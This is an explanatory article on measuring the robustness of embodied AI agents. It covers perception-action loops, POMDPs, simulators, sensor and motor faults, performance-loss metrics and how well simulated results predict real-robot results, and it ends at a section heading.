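# Robustness of embodied AI agents in simulated and multi-agent environments

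## What is an embodied agent, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner and a program that steers a virtual camera through a computer model of a flat. Robustness is the degree to which such an agent keeps doing its task when its sensors, its instructions, the physics around it or the other agents differ from those in training. Much of the research uses simulators, which let researchers simulate a smeared lens or a disabled motor cheaply, safely and in the same way each time.

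Some writers, including Feng, Xue and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Embodied AI* (2025), restrict embodied AI to agents with physical bodies. The wider definition, which includes simulated bodies, suits research on robustness better because many of the agents studied have never run on hardware.

### The loop of perception and action

Feng and colleagues describe a cycle in which sensors deliver information, the agent processes it and picks an action, the action changes the surroundings, and the changed surroundings produce the next sensor readings. Suppose a household robot is told to fetch a mug from the kitchen. Its camera delivers an image of the hallway. Its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent has perceived into an action, outputs "move ahead", and the wheels carry the robot forward a quarter of a metre. The camera then delivers a different image, and the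 policy chooses again. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to success, failure or the step limit, and it can last hundreds of these cycles.

Suppose that at step 12 sunlight on the lens makes the bathroom door look like the kitchen door, and the agent goes through it. From step 13 onwards the glare is gone and every image is sharp, but the images show the bathroom, and the mug is in none of them. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because labelling a cat as a dog doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

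Small errors can build up in the same way. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), a robustness test for navigation agents, includes a fault that makes each 25 cm forward step veer by 10 degrees, which puts the robot about 4 cm to one side. After five steps without correction, the robot is off its line by more than the 20 cm of error allowed in the task of reaching a coordinate. The loop also lets the robot correct errors, which the photograph sorter cannot do. If the next image shows that the doorway has shifted to the left, the robot can turn back towards it. Whether an error grows or shrinks therefore depends on the policy, and probably on whether the agent was ever in a similar off-course position during training.

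### Acting on incomplete information

The usual formal description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it through a robot in an office building whose wheels sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes take a corridor for a corner. A POMDP has six parts:

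- S, the possible states of the world (where the robot is, where the mug is, which doors stand open)
- A, the actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means the agent receives the observation o but never the state s. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

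Since one image rarely settles where the robot is, a good policy needs memory. The exact form of that memory is a belief state b, a probability for every possible state. After action a and observation o, the update is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a row of four squares. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. "East" and "west" work nine times in ten and otherwise move the robot the opposite way; a robot that meets the end of the row stays put. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each non-goal square. It goes east twice without seeing the goal, and the update then puts 74% on the rightmost square, 16% on the second and 10% on the first.

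The same row shows how a robustness failure can arise even when the robot calculates correctly. Suppose someone connects the motors backwards, so that "east" drives the robot west nine times in ten. After the same two actions and the same two observations, the true probability that the robot is in the leftmost square is 90%, and the probability that it is in the rightmost is about half a percent. The robot still computes 74% for the rightmost because it still uses the T for the original wiring. Neural-network agents seldom carry out this update explicitly. Instead, they keep maps or a learned summary of past images, which also depend on regularities of the training conditions.

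A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, extends the POMDP to several agents that share a goal. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give each agent i its own actions aⁱ and observations oⁱ. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) and the single shared reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) depend on the state and the actions of all m agents. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of observations. With one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP. In their example, two robots push a box, and because communicating takes time they could spend pushing, each must decide what to do between messages using only its own sensors. In the basic model, agents cannot explicitly share information (*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, 2026), so a designer who wants messages has to add them, for instance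 as extra actions for the sender and extra observations for the receiver.

Decentralisation makes the problem much harder. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, even with only two agents, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given total reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. In practice, teams learn approximate policies by trial and error. For one robot, its partner's habits are then part of how the world responds, like friction, and a new partner amounts to a change in T.

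### The tasks

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define two recurring navigation tasks. In point-goal navigation, the agent must reach a coordinate using a camera and a sensor that works as GPS and compass. It can move ahead 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or declare that it has arrived, and it succeeds only if it declares this within 20 cm of the target. In object-goal navigation, the agent has no positioning sensor and must find an object of a given category, such as a television. It must stop within a metre of the object with it in view, so it has to recognise the object as well as navigate to it.

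Other navigation agents follow a route that a person has described in words, a task called vision-and-language navigation. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) traces the task to the Room-to-Room dataset, in which the agent jumps between panoramic photographs about two metres apart. A later version lets the agent move continuously. The instructions are text, even when they are meant to represent speech, so the agent cannot mishear them.

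In household tasks, the agent must also change objects. It may have to carry things between rooms, or do a chore that combines walking, opening, picking up and putting down. In arm manipulation, the body usually stays in place and the agent handles objects with a gripper. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot arms, describes such a task by an instruction ("pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket"), a configuration of the scene, and a test that returns success or failure for the whole sequence of movements.

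### The simulators

Wong and colleagues distinguish two layers of a simulator. The physics engine computes how bodies move and collide. The simulation platform adds scenes, camera images, sensors, robot models and tasks. Failures that depend on something either layer omits cannot occur in a test, so the choice of simulator limits which failures a researcher can observe.

AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, offers near-photorealistic rooms full of objects that an agent can open, slice or switch on. It handles collisions between rigid bodies. According to *Aligning Cyber Space with Physical World* (2024), it changes the state of objects directly, whereas some other simulators require the agent to move hinged parts physically. In AI2-THOR, a fridge door can open without the agent pulling the handle. A related platform, RoboTHOR, provides both simulated and physical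 environments, according to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023). When Chattopadhyay and colleagues built their test on RoboTHOR, it could not give floors within one flat different levels of friction, and they imitated slippery ground by changing the length of the robot's steps.

Habitat, by contrast, is best known for scenes scanned from real buildings. According to *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), scans look more like the real place, but scenes assembled from separate 3D models have cleanly divided objects that are easier to give movable parts. Habitat's simulator renders thousands of frames per second, and a companion library defines the tasks. The simulator now includes rigid-body physics and models of camera noise, though Wong and colleagues list no cloth, soft bodies or fluids for it.

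VirtualHome models activities more than physics. *UniETP* (2026) describes VirtualHome's household routines as executable programs, and *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) reports that they average 10 to 30 high-level actions, such as "grab the cup". This suits a test of whether a language model can plan a chore, but VirtualHome doesn't simulate a cup slipping out of wet fingers.

MuJoCo, short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact", is a physics engine that is good at simulating the forces in jointed bodies that touch things. Wong and colleagues point out that its soft contact model can let bodies sink into each other on impact, and that its plain rendering makes it a poor source of realistic camera images. NVIDIA's Isaac family has a wider range of features but needs more powerful hardware. Isaac Gym, from 2021, runs thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor.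 *A Survey: Learning Embodied Intelligence from Physical Simulators and World Models* (2025) notes that it lacks ray tracing, fluids and laser range-finders. Isaac Sim has all three, as well as cloth and soft bodies, and works with Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training policies. Precision tasks in Isaac Sim remain sensitive to the settings of the physics solver.

### Where a disturbance enters the loop

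A perturbation is a controlled change that a researcher makes to the agent's situation during a test. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), sorts perturbations by whether they change what the agent observes, the action it sends out, or the environment itself. Researchers can also perturb the instructions an agent receives or the other agents around it.

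| Point of entry | What changes | Example with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The sensor reading, while the world stays the same | Dirt on the lens; a narrower field of view |
| Instruction | The wording or accuracy of the command | "Get my coffee cup" in place of "fetch the mug" |
| Action | What the body does with a command | The motor for left turns fails |
| Physics | The way the world responds | A slippery floor; a heavier mug |
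| Partner | The policy of an agent with the same goal | A second robot waits at doors where the old one went first |
| Opponent | The policy of an agent with a contrary goal | Another robot blocks the kitchen door |
| Communication | Messages between agents | "The mug is in the sink" arrives late, garbled or not at all |

The borders between these categories are partly conventional. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count a dead motor as a change in dynamics, while under Gu and colleagues' scheme it is a disturbed action. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a robot that keeps hitting the left doorpost may have a tilted camera or a dragging wheel, and a better image encoder will help only if the camera is at fault.

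A fair perturbation leaves the task unchanged. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* requires that the goal and the test of success stay the same and that the task remain physically possible after the change. If an instruction to fetch a mug is changed to ask for a plate, the goal is different. A robot that still brings the mug has misunderstood the new instruction, but one that brings the plate should not be counted as failing the original task.

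The same benchmark divides changes by their timing. A static shift is in place before the episode begins, and its settings or fault rule stay fixed to the end. For example, the basket is in an unfamiliar spot, or the camera has a new angle. Noise that differs at every step is also static if the rule that generates it never changes. A runtime shift begins while the agent is acting, when an event in the episode triggers it. For example, the basket moves after the gripper has closed on the can. Runtime shifts also require the agent to abandon a course of action that was correct a moment earlier.

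### Noise, shift and adversary

Three kinds of disturbance can enter at the same point but differ greatly in how hard they are to handle. Random noise comes from a fixed distribution and does not depend on what the agent is doing. A shift in conditions is a lasting change in one direction. An adversary chooses the most damaging disturbance within a size limit.

Two of the faults in *ROBUSTNAV* illustrate the first contrast. One draws the length of each step independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 cm, the intended length, and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The other adds a constant error throughout the episode, for instance making every step 5 cm too short. Over 20 steps without correction, the random errors partly cancel and typically leave the robot about 45 cm from where it should be along its path. The constant error leaves it a metre short, even though 5 cm is less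 than the random error usually is on a single step.

Let U be the set of disturbances the adversary is permitted to use, and J(π, u) the total reward that policy π earns under disturbance u. A test with random noise estimates the average of J over U, while a worst-case test searches for the minimum. The minimum cannot exceed the average, so a score under noise gives only an upper limit on the agent's reward against an adversary limited to the same disturbances. How close a worst-case test comes to the minimum depends on the attacker. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses both greedy attacks, which seek the most harmful change at the present step, and attackers that learn over many episodes. A learned attacker can choose a change that does no immediate harm but lowers the team's reward later.

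Tampering with an agent's signals is also different from opposing it inside the environment. Gu and colleagues include a task in which one robot arm tries to open a door while a second arm gets in its way. The second arm acts through its own body, under the same physics, without tampering with the first arm's images or motor commands. Because the two arms have opposing goals, a Dec-POMDP, which assumes a shared reward, doesn't describe this task.

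### Competence, robustness and safety

Robustness is different from competence, which is how well an agent performs in the clean condition, the undisturbed baseline. Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected total reward under disturbance, which mixes the two. A strong agent that loses half its performance in fog can still outscore a weak one that loses nothing, and an agent that always fails in clear conditions has no performance to lose. Comparisons therefore need the clean score beside the disturbed one. Li and colleagues also separate robustness from resilience, the ability to recover after a disturbance has ended. They measure resilience by starting the agent in a state that a disturbance has produced and then applying no further disturbance. An agent can cope with steady noise and still fail to recover from an unusual starting position.

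Safety concerns the harm an agent does while pursuing its goal, whether or not it succeeds. Gu and colleagues therefore use separate safety tasks with added constraints, such as a speed limit or a ban on falling over. Wong and colleagues describe a measure that counts the episodes in which a navigation agent breaks a commonsense rule, for example by jaywalking. A robot is robust but unsafe if it delivers a mug in any lighting but hits a cat on the way, and it may be safe but not robust if it stops at the first blurred image.

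## How is a loss of performance measured, and does a simulated loss predict a real one?

### Scoring the episodes

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. It ignores how the agent got there, so navigation researchers usually also report SPL, or success weighted by path length. For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that travels 8 metres to a goal 6 metres away scores 0.75 for that episode. An agent that takes the perfect route and then stops too early scores 0.

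The same perturbation can affect the two scores quite differently. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues added wheel noise modelled on a real robot to a camera-guided agent, its success rate in reaching a coordinate fell only from 98.8% to 96.0%, but its SPL fell from 83.1% to 67.8% because the agent still usually arrived but took longer routes. Other tasks have their own scores, such as total reward or the share of waypoints that a team reaches. The measures of loss below work with any score where higher is better.

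### From two scores to one loss

Let P(0) be the score in the clean condition and P(σ) the score at severity σ, the strength setting of the perturbation. Three measures of loss are common:

- absolute drop = P(0) − P(σ), in percentage points
- normalised drop = [P(0) − P(σ)] / P(0)
- retention = P(σ) / P(0), which is one minus the normalised drop

The choice between them can reverse a verdict. One of the faults in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test is "spatter", simulated dirt or water on the lens. At its highest severity, it had these effects on agents that see only through a colour camera:

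| | Reaching a coordinate | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success rate | 98.82% | 31.05% |
| Success rate with spatter | 33.58% | 6.76% |
| Absolute drop | 65.2 points | 24.3 points |
| Normalised drop | 66% | 78% |
| Retention | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The coordinate task suffers far more when the loss is measured by absolute drop, but the object search suffers more when it is measured by retention. The object-search agent's clean score was only 31%, so it could not have lost more than 31 points, and dividing by the clean score removes that ceiling. Someone who plans to send a robot on a hundred errands will care about the 65 extra failures, while someone who wants to know how much of a skill remains when the lens is dirty will prefer retention. A third measure is the ratio of failure rates, which rise by a factor of 56 in the coordinate task (from 1.2% to 66.4%) and by only 1.35 in the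 object search. No single measure is enough, which is one more reason to report both raw scores.

Retention is also misleading for agents that can barely do the task. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) degraded the messages within simulated teams that need them to learn where to go. Teams that ignored all messages wandered at random and completed 3.6% of their waypoints, however degraded the messages were. Their normalised drop was therefore 0%, the best possible, while teams that completed 96.7% in the clean condition lost between 64% and 69% on average at the highest severities. Ranking the teams by drop alone would put those that ignored messages first. Bansal and Gangwani call their 0% drop trivial robustness.

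The same 3.6% floor distorts the scores of the competent teams. When their bandwidth fell to zero, they also completed 3.6%, a normalised drop of 96.3%, although they had lost all the benefit of messages. Subtracting 3.6% from both scores before dividing gives a retention of zero, which reflects that loss better. To make this correction, a researcher must measure what an agent achieves by chance.

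### Severity curves and changes of rank

Testing a fault at one severity measures performance at that severity only. Bansal and Gangwani run each fault at eleven evenly spaced severities, from none to the maximum, and plot P(σ) against σ. In their packet-loss test, the gap between teams that sent each message once and teams that sent it twice depended on the loss rate. With 80% of messages lost, the teams completed 10.0% and 21.9% of waypoints respectively, a gap of 12 percentage points. With 40% lost, they completed 55.0% and 86.1%, a gap of 31 points.

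The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Joining the scores at 0%, 40% and 80% loss with straight lines and dividing the area beneath them by the width of the range gives (96.7 + 2 × 55.0 + 10.0) / 4 = 54.2 for single messages and 72.7 for double ones. This is the average score if every loss rate in the range is equally likely, which is seldom true. Bansal and Gangwani cite loss rates of 5% to 30% for wireless links between robots, so more than half of this area comes from conditions that such robots would rarely meet. A steady decline and a sudden drop can also give the same area, so the area doesn't show an engineer where a sudden drop occurs and which conditions the robot should avoid.

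Severity settings don't carry over from one benchmark to another either. Chattopadhyay and colleagues number theirs from 1 to 5 and report results for the most severe. In *NavTrust*, a later robustness test for navigation, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) use a scale from 0 to 1 and mostly test at 0.5 or 0.6. Both benchmarks include spatter, but a severity of 5 on the first scale has no defined equivalent on the second.

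Rank stability measures whether the agents stay in the same order as severity rises. In one of Bansal and Gangwani's tasks, teams of four agents detect objects, and some teams share what they see. In the clean condition, teams that share and teams that don't both score 95.8 on a 100-point measure of detection accuracy. When the shared reports are badly out of date, the teams that share fall to 14.0 and the others stay at 95.8. The teams that don't share deserve to rank first here, because they do the task well.

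### Averages and worst cases

Many benchmarks average over a set of perturbations. Jiang and colleagues define a retention score for agent a over K corruptions as

PRS(a) = (1/K) · Σₖ mₐ,ₖ / mₐ,₀

where mₐ,₀ is the agent's clean score and mₐ,ₖ its score under corruption k. They report the absolute scores alongside it because, as they note, it becomes uninformative for agents near the performance floor. Averaging causes trouble for competent agents too. L3MVN, one of the object-searching agents they tested, succeeds in 50% of clean episodes. With four different faults in its depth sensor, it succeeds in 2%, 25%, 34% and 51%. Its average retention is 0.56 and its worst is 0.04, and a buyer whose sensor has the first fault will get the 0.04. (The last figure gives a retention of 1.02. Values slightly above 1 are usually chance.)

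For agents that learn from reward, Li and colleagues give separate formulas for robustness and resilience, both of them averages:

J_robust(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], with u ~ U, s₀ ~ ρ₀, and u acting throughout

J_resilience(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], with u ~ U, a start in state sᵤ ~ ρᵤ at time tᵤ, and no disturbance afterwards

Here E is the expected value, π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor. U is the distribution of disturbances, ρ₀ is the distribution of ordinary starting states, and ρᵤ is the distribution of states the agent is left in by disturbance u. The second sum begins at tᵤ. For the robot sent to fetch a mug, the first formula measures performance over the whole trip with glare on the lens, and the second measures performance in the bathroom after the glare has gone.

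For changes to the environment, such as a different mass or speed, Li and colleagues instead report a worst-case score. They draw 50 settings at random, run each once and take the worst result. This score depends on the number of draws. If a team fails in 5% of settings, 50 draws will include at least one failure 92% of the time, but 10 draws only 40% of the time. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers searched equally hard, and worst-case scores should not be listed in the same column as averages.

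### How much of a difference is chance?

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the n episodes are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 1,100 episodes for the coordinate task, so a success rate of 34% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. In a test with 96 tasks, a success rate of 76% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true rate in the smaller test could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 85%.

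The reversal in the spatter example passes this check. The retentions of 0.34 and 0.22 have standard errors of about 0.01 and 0.03, so the gap between them is roughly four times its own standard error. Smaller effects in the same data fail the check. With the robot-based wheel noise, the object-search agent succeeded in 32.5% of episodes, compared with 31.05% in the clean condition. This difference of about 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, so it is no evidence that noise helps.

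Even these errors are probably too small, because the 1,100 episodes take place in only 15 simulated flats, and episodes in the same flat tend to succeed or fail together. The formula also treats the trained agent as fixed, but a second training run with a different random seed could produce an agent that copes better or worse with the same dirty lens.

Researchers can reduce the error without running more episodes by testing both conditions on the same tasks and comparing task by task. Suppose an agent completes 73 of 96 tasks in the clean condition and 66 under a perturbation, a drop of 7.3 points. If the two tests used different tasks, the standard error of the drop would be about 6.4 points, and the result would mean little. If they used the same tasks, the researcher can count how many changed. Say eight went from success to failure and one from failure to success. With b tasks lost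 and c gained, the standard error is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which comes to 3.0 points here. If the perturbation made no difference, each of the nine changed tasks would be equally likely to have gone either way, and a split as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. The 87 tasks that came out the same both times no longer add noise. Jiang and colleagues compare each perturbed episode with its clean counterpart, and Bansal and Gangwani reuse the same random seeds in every condition, which has the same effect.

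### Testing the simulator against a real robot

None of these precautions shows that a real robot would suffer the same loss, so researchers run the same agents in simulation and in reality and compare the scores.

In an early study of this kind, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) worked on coordinate navigation in the Habitat simulator. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three layouts, scanned each layout into the simulator, and sent nine trained agents along the same routes in both the room and the simulator. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and repeating them in simulation took less than a minute.

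Their measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, is the ordinary Pearson correlation across agents:

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

where sᵢ and rᵢ are agent i's scores in simulation and reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over agents. A value near 1 means that agents with better simulated scores also do better on the robot, roughly in proportion. A value near 0 means that the simulated score is no guide.

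When the simulator used the settings of a public 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for success rate. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. When the agents were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and reality.

Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, and agents had learned to use this to get round corners. The real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through the wall, and the shorter measured path raised the agent's SPL. With sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, though five pairs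 still changed order. One camera-only agent scored an SPL of 0.69 in the contest simulator, 0.42 in the corrected simulator and 0.44 on the real robot.

These higher figures somewhat overstate how well the simulator predicts real performance, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and wheel noise on the same nine agents in the same room and kept the one with the highest correlation. A fairer test would apply the chosen settings to new agents. The best setting had no wheel noise, even though the noise model came from measurements of that type of robot. Adding a realistic-looking disturbance had made the simulator less predictive, and perturbations designed by intuition may do the same.

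### Recent comparisons: good rankings, poor rates

Most of the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 concern robot arms run by vision-language-action policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. They typically report two statistics in addition to Pearson's. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it only asks whether the order is right. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, asks how costly the errors of order are:

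MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| · [1 if simulation and reality order i and j differently, otherwise 0]

*SimFoundry* (2026) explains that each policy contributes the largest real performance gap among the pairs in which simulation ranked it incorrectly against another policy. Misranking two policies that perform almost equally on the robot therefore adds little to the measured error.

In clean conditions, simulated and real rankings usually agree well. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical robot with a neural network that predicts what the cameras would see, and obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 and 0.98 for picking up objects, against 752 real attempts. Its correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but with fewer real attempts and wider error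 bars.

Absolute success rates agree much less well. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. The better policy was the same in simulation as on the robot in eight of them, but the simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average. In the ninth, the policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the robot but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. The MMRV for that pair would be only 0.05, because the real success rates differ by only 5 points. The real order may be uncertain too, since it would take roughly 750 real attempts with each policy for a 5-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

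Simulation errors can also run mostly in one direction. In *DREAM* (2026), simulation ranked three policies correctly on both tasks but put their success rates 7 to 14 points too low, with one exception. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) likewise reports that simulation ranked eight policy variants accurately but underestimated their success rates. An equal offset in both conditions distorts retention but not the absolute drop. If a policy falls from 80% to 40% on the robot and simulation underestimates both rates by 10 points, the simulated drop is still 40 points, but the simulated retention is 0.43 instead of 0.50. If simulation underestimates the two rates by different amounts, both measures are wrong.

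A high correlation between simulated and real performance is weaker evidence when it rests on few policies. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would be right one time in six. *RoboLab* (2026) reports a perfect Spearman correlation from four policies, which a random ranking would produce one time in 24. It also reports a Pearson correlation of 0.68. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator on a single task with three policies. Two succeeded both in simulation and in the real world, and the third failed in both.

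*H2RBench* (2026) tests four methods per task and pools the 16 pairs of method and task to get a steadier estimate of the correlation between simulated and real performance. But if some tasks are easy and others hard in both settings, the pooled correlation can be high even when simulation ranks the methods wrongly within each task.

Running more simulated episodes reduces the uncertainty in simulated success rates, but reducing it in real success rates takes more trials on the real robot. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the confidence intervals for simulated success rates were wide when every simulated start was matched to a real one, and narrower with 200 simulated starts.

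### Does the loss itself carry over?

Good rankings in clean conditions don't establish that a perturbation hurts equally in both worlds. The most direct evidence comes from *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, on a real robot and in up to three simulated benchmarks. The researchers perturbed the camera image (blur, contrast, lighting), the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and the objects themselves, which they replaced with unfamiliar ones. The Spearman correlations between simulated and real rankings were:

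| Perturbation | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| New objects | 0.50 | not covered | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

These values are clearly lower than most of the clean ones above, and no simulator is best for every perturbation. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matches the ranking on the robot exactly when the instructions change, but is useless when the image changes. Under image perturbations, GR00T N1.7 was best on the robot but fourth in VLA-Arena, while π₀-FAST was worst on the robot but second in VLA-Arena.

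To find which perturbations hurt most, the researchers also scaled each policy's losses from 0 for the least damaging perturbation to 1 for the most damaging. On the robot, unfamiliar objects scored 1.00 on average, layout changes 0.68, instructions 0.24 and image changes 0.01. REALM reproduced that order, with 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena, layout changes did the most damage, at 1.00, and unfamiliar objects scored only 0.30, so a developer relying on it would have worked on the wrong weakness. The scale deliberately removes the size of the losses, and it compares perturbations with one another, not with the clean condition. Even REALM's good match therefore does not show whether a 20-point loss in simulation means a 20-point loss on the robot.

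Some of the disagreement may be noise in the real trials. Each policy had five real attempts at each task under each perturbation, or 45 per perturbation across the nine tasks, so the standard error can be up to 7.5 points. With only five policies, a random ranking would also reach a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The individual cells of the table are therefore weak evidence, though the averages are somewhat stronger.

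Fine-tuning the policies on a small number of demonstrations in REALM made the simulated results match the real ones more closely. The average ranking correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of sensitivities matched the real one less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and reacted less to changes such as new wording. The fine-tuning is meant to calibrate the measurement, and it lowered the policies' success rates on some tasks.

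All of this evidence concerns one type of robot at a table. For navigation, Jiang and colleagues tested two of their agents on a real robot with corrupted images and instructions. The failures were broadly similar to those in simulation, but two agents are too few to establish a correlation between simulated and real losses.

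## How much do navigation agents lose when cameras, instructions or motors go wrong?

Navigation agents lose anywhere from none to all of their success, depending on which part fails and what the agent uses it for. *ROBUSTNAV*, a 2021 test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, showed this range. *SpikingNav* (2026) tests new agents on the same seven image corruptions.

### RobustNav: the same faults on two tasks

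Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their agents in 60 simulated flats and tested them in 15 others. Each agent processes its camera image with ResNet-18, a network already trained to classify photographs. Further layers with a memory then pick the next action. These layers learned to navigate by trial and error, while ResNet-18 stayed fixed. Training included small wheel errors, typically 5 mm per step, but no damaged images, so every image fault in the test was new to the agents.

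Seven faults affect the colour camera: low light, motion blur, a cracked lens, defocus blur, speckle noise (graininess), a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees, and spatter. Four affect movement: a constant error in steps or turns, a random error, a sideways drift, and a motor failure that disables turns in one direction for the whole episode. The table gives success rates in percent. For faults with several severity levels, it uses the highest. The first column of numbers shows how often ResNet-18 alone correctly classifies an ordinary photograph under the same fault.

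| Fault | Classifying photographs | Coordinate, camera only | Coordinate, camera and depth | Object, camera only | Object, camera and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76 | 98.82 | 98.54 | 31.05 | 35.62 |
| Low light | 35.76 | 94.36 | 99.45 | 10.78 | 21.64 |
| Motion blur | 10.11 | 95.72 | 99.36 | 10.59 | 20.27 |
| Cracked lens | 57.71 | 82.07 | 95.72 | 7.21 | 24.29 |
| Defocus blur | 9.39 | 75.89 | 99.09 | 5.02 | 19.18 |
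| Speckle noise | 7.79 | 67.42 | 98.73 | 9.04 | 18.63 |
| Narrow view | 45.44 | 42.49 | 89.08 | 9.77 | 9.86 |
| Spatter | 19.73 | 33.58 | 98.91 | 6.76 | 21.10 |
| Constant movement error | – | 92.81 | 93.36 | 31.51 | 31.96 |
| Random movement error | – | 94.72 | 96.72 | 30.87 | 35.62 |
| Sideways drift | – | 95.72 | 93.36 | 29.68 | 34.06 |
| Motor failure | – | 20.56 | 20.56 | 4.20 | 6.39 |

With spatter on the camera lens, the camera-only agent reached its goal coordinate in 33.58% of episodes, while the agent that also had a depth sensor, which stayed clean, reached it in 98.91%. The agent with depth hardly needs the colour image in this task, because the GPS-and-compass sensor gives the direction and distance of the goal, and the depth sensor gives the distance to walls and furniture. An agent searching for an object, such as a television, needs the colour image to recognise it. With spatter,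 the object-search agent with depth kept 59% of the success rate it had with a clean lens, compared with 22% for the one without depth.

The dead motor cut success in the coordinate task to 20.56%, with or without a depth sensor. The task was still physically possible, because eleven right turns leave a robot facing 30 degrees to the left. But both turns had always worked in training, so the agents had no reason to learn this detour. A depth sensor measures the distance to a wall more exactly, which doesn't help the robot turn left.

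Faults that ruin image classification may hardly affect navigation. Motion blur cuts ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.76% to 10.11%, yet the coordinate agent, which uses the same network, still succeeds in 95.72% of episodes. Across the seven image faults, classification accuracy barely predicts the camera-only agent's success in the coordinate task (Spearman correlation 0.04). Object detection is no better a predictor. A detector trained on images from AI2-THOR fell from 63 points to 8 under spatter and to 7 in low light, but the coordinate agent lost 65 points under spatter and only 4 in low light. One likely reason is that blur and darkness remove fine texture but leave the outline of a doorway, while spatter and a narrow view hide parts of the room. The agent can also correct a misreading at the next step.

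The loss depends strongly on distance, which the average over all episodes does not show. With spatter on the lens, the camera-only agent reached 75% of target coordinates within 2.3 metres but only 10% of those more than 4.4 metres away. Without faults, it reached about 98% or more at every distance. A benchmark with longer routes would have reported a larger loss from the same spatter. The effect of severity differs between faults. Between severity 3 and severity 5, success fell from 89% to 67% with speckle noise but only from 38% to 35% with spatter.

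### Collisions, distance and stopping

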